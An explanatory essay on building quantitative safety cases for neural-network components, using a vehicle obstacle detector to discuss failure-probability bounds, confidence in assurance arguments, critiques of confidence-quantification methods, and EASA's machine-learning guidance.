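Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' chances of failing on a given kind of encounter, and the covariance measures how much the same encounters tend to be difficult for both. In the example the covariance is 0.000099, so it accounts for nearly all of the joint failures. The covariance can also be negative, as it would be if the camera network missed obstacles only in the dark and the scanner missed them only in daylight. The two channels would then never both fail, which is the reason for pairing different kinds of sensor.

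Zhao and colleagues call dividing a target between two channels an open challenge, because a hard demand is likely to make both fail. They mention two arrangements designed for networks. In one, several networks vote, which helps little if they were trained on the same images and fail on the same inputs. In the other, a simpler classifier that engineers can formally verify takes over when the main network's confidence is low, but this gives no protection when the main network is confidently wrong.

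A stricter pfd for each channel can bring the vehicle back within its target. If each channel missed only 1% of the hard obstacles, its pfd would be 0.0001 and both would miss on one encounter in a million. The detector's requirement of 0.0001 therefore suits this vehicle, as long as it applies to encounters rather than single images. But the pfd alone does not determine how often both channels miss together. If each channel instead had a 10% miss rate on 0.1% of encounters, its pfd would still be 0.0001, but both would miss ten times as often and the vehicle would fail at three times its target rate.

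If nothing is known about the dependence between the channels, the only safe assumption is that the pair fails as often as its better channel. Since the brakes and planner use half of the allowance, one channel alone would then need a pfd of 0.000002. Demonstrating that figure by testing the pair directly takes about 1.5 million encounters without a joint miss. If the channels never both miss an easy obstacle, 15,000 hard encounters would be enough, but collecting those on the road still takes 1.5 million encounters in total. This reduces the testing only if testers can stage hard encounters realistically.

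### Joining the bound to its evidence

Dong and colleagues' template places the claim about the network below the fault tree, with a side-claim that the tree is sufficient. Dong and colleagues illustrate how to support that side-claim but do not develop the support in full. Their argument also covers only classification, not locating objects, tracking them or detecting them in time. A detector that labels a pedestrian correctly but a second too late could meet its pfd requirement and still contribute to a collision.

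The table sets out an argument for the obstacle detector. Each row supports the one above it.

| Claim | Support | Assumption | Observation in use that would refute the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads | It meets all its safety requirements | The list of hazards is complete | Someone comes to harm in a way that is not on the list |
| It fails to brake on at most 4 in a million encounters that need braking | The fault tree and a bound for each component | The tree includes every route to failure and allows for shared difficulties | The camera network and scanner both miss two obstacles in 100,000 encounters |
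| The network's pfd in use is at most 0.0001 | The same bound for the test encounters | The test had the same mix of encounters as the roads | Hard encounters make up 3% of the total instead of 1% |
| The pfd on the test mix is at most 0.0001, with 95% confidence | 30,000 encounters without a failure | Encounters are independent, and the testers chose the network and the stopping rule in advance | Misses come in runs, on one street or one evening |
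| The network did not fail in the test | The labels agree with its outputs | The labels are correct | An audit of stored images finds a pedestrian that the network and the labellers both missed |
| The results apply to this vehicle | The testers ran the network it carries | The network, camera and computer are unchanged | Its outputs on replayed images differ from those in the test |

A single miss on the road would not refute the bound. With a pfd of 0.0001, a fleet of 100 cars would have about one miss every 100 hours, and the scanner should catch nearly all of these. The company should decide beforehand how many misses would lead it to withdraw the claim. Seven in 30,000 encounters would be a reasonable threshold, because that many or more would happen only about 3% of the time if the pfd were 0.0001.

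A change in the mix of encounters shows up sooner than an increase in misses. Dong and colleagues suggest running an algorithm on live data to detect sudden changes.

The last row is harder to support for an application built on another company's language model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider may update the model without notice. After such an update, the application's owner has test results for a model that is no longer in use.

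### Confidence in the argument itself

The 95% in the table covers only sampling error, not wrong labels, a missing hazard or an incomplete tree. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish probabilities inside an argument, such as a pfd, from an assessor's confidence that its claims are true. They think it can be useful to put numbers on both.

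Describing a probability in words can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster as a case where numbers did harm. Engineers had serious concerns beforehand about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that ignored the possibility of catastrophic failure.

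Their earlier methods either multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim or added up the doubts. With six claims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 74% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts gives 70%. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both always give very low confidence in the top claim, whatever the structure of the argument. In the new method, the formula depends on how the supporting claims work together.

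- If two claims address the same doubt in different ways, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the overall confidence falls from 99.5% to just under 90%.
- If each claim covers a separate part of the risk, the assessor takes a weighted average. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in parts that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk gives 90.5%.
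- If every claim has to hold for the next one to matter, the assessor multiplies the confidences. One example is a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of attack, update its safety case and switch the system off. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in those steps, the result is 22%.

The detector's argument is of the last kind, since an error in any row can undermine the conclusion. To be 95% confident overall, the assessor must be more than 99% confident in each of the six rows. Few people could justify that much confidence in a statement such as "the list of hazards is complete".

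Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for the effect of a wrong argument on risk:

$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok}$$

P_ok is the confidence that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is correct, and R_¬ok is the risk if it is not. Suppose the detector's pfd is 0.0001 if the argument is correct and 0.01 if it is not. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall pfd is about 0.0006. Making the bound ten times tighter lowers this only to 0.0005, while raising the confidence to 99% lowers it to 0.0002. The builders would therefore gain more from checking the labels and the fault tree than from running a longer test.

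### Bayesian networks and subjective logic

The simple formulas do not work well when one mistake can affect several claims. For example, a vague definition of "obstacle" could cause errors in both the network's outputs and the labels on the test images. A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences and a table of probabilities for each quantity.

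Bloomfield and Rushby build one for software testing, in which a wrong specification makes both the program and the test oracle more likely to be wrong. They give an incorrect program a 5% chance of passing its tests if the oracle is correct and 30% if it is wrong. They report that an incorrect program passes 33% of the time, but those inputs cannot give more than 30%. Recalculating from their tables gives about 14%. If the testers first confirm that the specification is easy to test, the recalculated figure drops to about 8%, whereas the paper reports 13%.

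The probabilities were invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that the relationships matter more than the values. Their conclusion that a poor oracle weakens the evidence still holds despite the error. But someone who looked only at the final confidence in a program that passed would hardly notice the error, because it changes that figure only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

Subjective logic, which Herd and colleagues use to estimate detection rates, distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. It gives each claim values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. A claim with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. If there are 50 observations for a claim and 50 against, belief and disbelief are each 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. An ordinary probability could be 50% in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such methods are plausible for weighing evidence, but think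 they are poorly suited to the logical steps that connect one claim to another.

### Implausible results and the replies to them

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such methods for NASA and found counterexamples to nine.

In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them is very poor. The method still rates the sufficiency of the whole argument at 0.77 out of 1, which counts as acceptable and is close to the 0.80 it would get with good evidence for every hazard. Graydon and Holloway then describe 19 of the well-covered hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence are the same, but the rating falls to 0.08 and the argument becomes unacceptable.

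Another method bases a rating on whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. The rating could be very high even if the list came from two engineers with a long history of incompetence, because that history counts as information.

The evidence in favour of the methods was thin. It included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system until strong evidence shows that they work. They suggested testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents.

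Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject these arguments before any calculation. The assessors first look for reasons the argument might be wrong and check that each step is logically sound. Very poor evidence about a hazard would fail that check, so good evidence elsewhere could not hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby also recalculate a case in which doubts about the list of hazards barely changed the result of one of the criticised methods. The table compares the resulting confidence that the system is safe. The last figure in the right-hand column is the result of applying their formula to Graydon and Holloway's input of 0.1%.

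| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Criticised method | Bloomfield and Rushby's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

The new formula clearly behaves better here. The reply is less convincing about how an assessor divides up the claims. Two equally weighted claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the first into ten claims, each still at 95%, and weights all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence. A firmer answer is to weight claims by risk, so that the ten new claims share the weight of the original one and the result stays at 72.5%, but this requires knowing how the risk is distributed.

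Checking soundness first also leaves the assessor with a difficult judgement about whether a claim held with 80% confidence counts as true. The new method is supported by worked examples that give sensible answers, and Graydon and Holloway found that kind of support inadequate for earlier methods. The method seems useful for finding the weakest step in an argument or comparing two ways of strengthening it, but there is much less reason to treat its final percentage as the probability that a vehicle is safe.

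### Numbers for some parts, reasoning for the rest

Herd and colleagues say that safety cases in industry already compromise by combining numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest, because complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required. Dong and colleagues also separate quantitative requirements from qualitative ones near the top of their template.

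For the obstacle detector, it makes sense to express the test result, the share of wrong labels and the mix of encounters as numbers, because people can count them. The completeness of the hazard list is better addressed in a written argument that outsiders can challenge, because a percentage would mostly reflect how confident the team felt.

With this compromise, readers may mistake the one precise figure for a measure of the whole case. A bound of 0.0001 looks just as good when the fault tree above it was built carelessly. Bloomfield and Rushby offer some protection by asking assessors to record each small remaining doubt and judge whether the doubts are acceptable together as well as individually. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

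### What standards and regulators ask for

Older standards already combine numbers with qualitative evidence. IEC 61508 sets a range of failure probabilities for a whole safety function, such as braking for obstacles. It does not require a failure probability for the software itself, and neither do ISO 26262 and aviation's DO-178C. For the most critical software, DO-178C instead sets 71 objectives, some of which concern the quality of the requirements.

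This leaves a gap for neural networks. A builder who follows IEC 61508 needs a figure for the braking function, and the camera network may contribute more to that figure than any other component. A bound from testing can supply the missing entry in the fault tree, but it does not replace the development work that the standard requires. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing standards could not be applied to systems that learn, and that there was no commonly accepted way to certify such systems.

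The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since published a second issue of its guidance on machine learning. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates this issue to March 2024. The guidance covers Level 1 systems, which enhance human abilities, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and may make decisions under human oversight. A central part of it is "learning assurance", a structured process for developing a trained system.

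EASA is also one of the regulators that ask for generalisation bounds. In March 2020, an early EASA project with the company Daedalean reported on whether neural networks could offer numerical guarantees. It is harder to explain how to obtain a useful bound than to ask for one. According to a report hosted by EASA, further research is needed to find practicable ways to comply with the guidance in several areas.

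EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. Its formal proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that this is the first of two steps, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards these area-specific requirements.

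A network on an airliner would have to meet a much stricter target than the road vehicle's. Suppose it has one critical demand per flight hour and a pfd of 0.0001. To stay within one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the crew and the other systems would have to recover from all but 1 in 100,000 of the network's failures. Human oversight provides some of that protection at Levels 1 and 2, but fog that hides a runway from the network may hide it from the pilots too.
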